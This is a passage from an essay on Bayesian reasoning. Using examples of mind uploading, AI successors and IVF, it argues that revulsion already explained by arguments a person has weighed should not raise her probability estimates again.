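Suppose a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and then you see your neighbour leave with an umbrella. If he took it because he looked at the sky, you have new evidence of rain. But if he only read the same forecast, raising your estimate to 80% would be a mistake, because you have learned nothing new.

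Someone who has already assessed the risks of replacement can make this mistake with her own revulsion. The woman in the earlier example thought an upload had an 80% chance of being conscious and, if it was, a 60% chance of being her, so she put her chance of dying at 52%. Suppose she then notices that uploading revolts her and applies a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her estimate to 68%. If it revolts her because she thinks "it would just be a copy", she already allowed for that possibility in the 60%, and the extra 16 points come from counting the same worry twice.

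To avoid this, the likelihood ratio has to take account of everything she has already considered:

P(revulsion | harm, known arguments) / P(revulsion | no harm, known arguments).

If the arguments she has weighed fully explain her revulsion, she would feel it equally whether or not the procedure was going to kill her. The ratio is then 1, and her estimate should stay at 52%. Revulsion can raise the estimate only if part of the feeling comes from a source the arguments left out.

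The same applies to the other worries. Someone who has put a 50% chance on AI successors having no experiences should not raise that figure because she shudders at the thought of a civilisation without experiences. Someone who disliked IVF in 1978 because it might cause birth defects had no reason to keep treating that dislike as a warning once studies had followed thousands of the children.

A person can look for an unexplained remainder in her revulsion by imagining a future in which none of the worries she has named applies. If she no longer recoils, her revulsion gives her no reason to change her estimates. If she still does, the remainder may be a sign of a danger nobody has named, but it may also be wariness of the unfamiliar or a wish for human beings to continue. That wish belongs in *M*, as something she would lose, and should not change her estimate of *h*.
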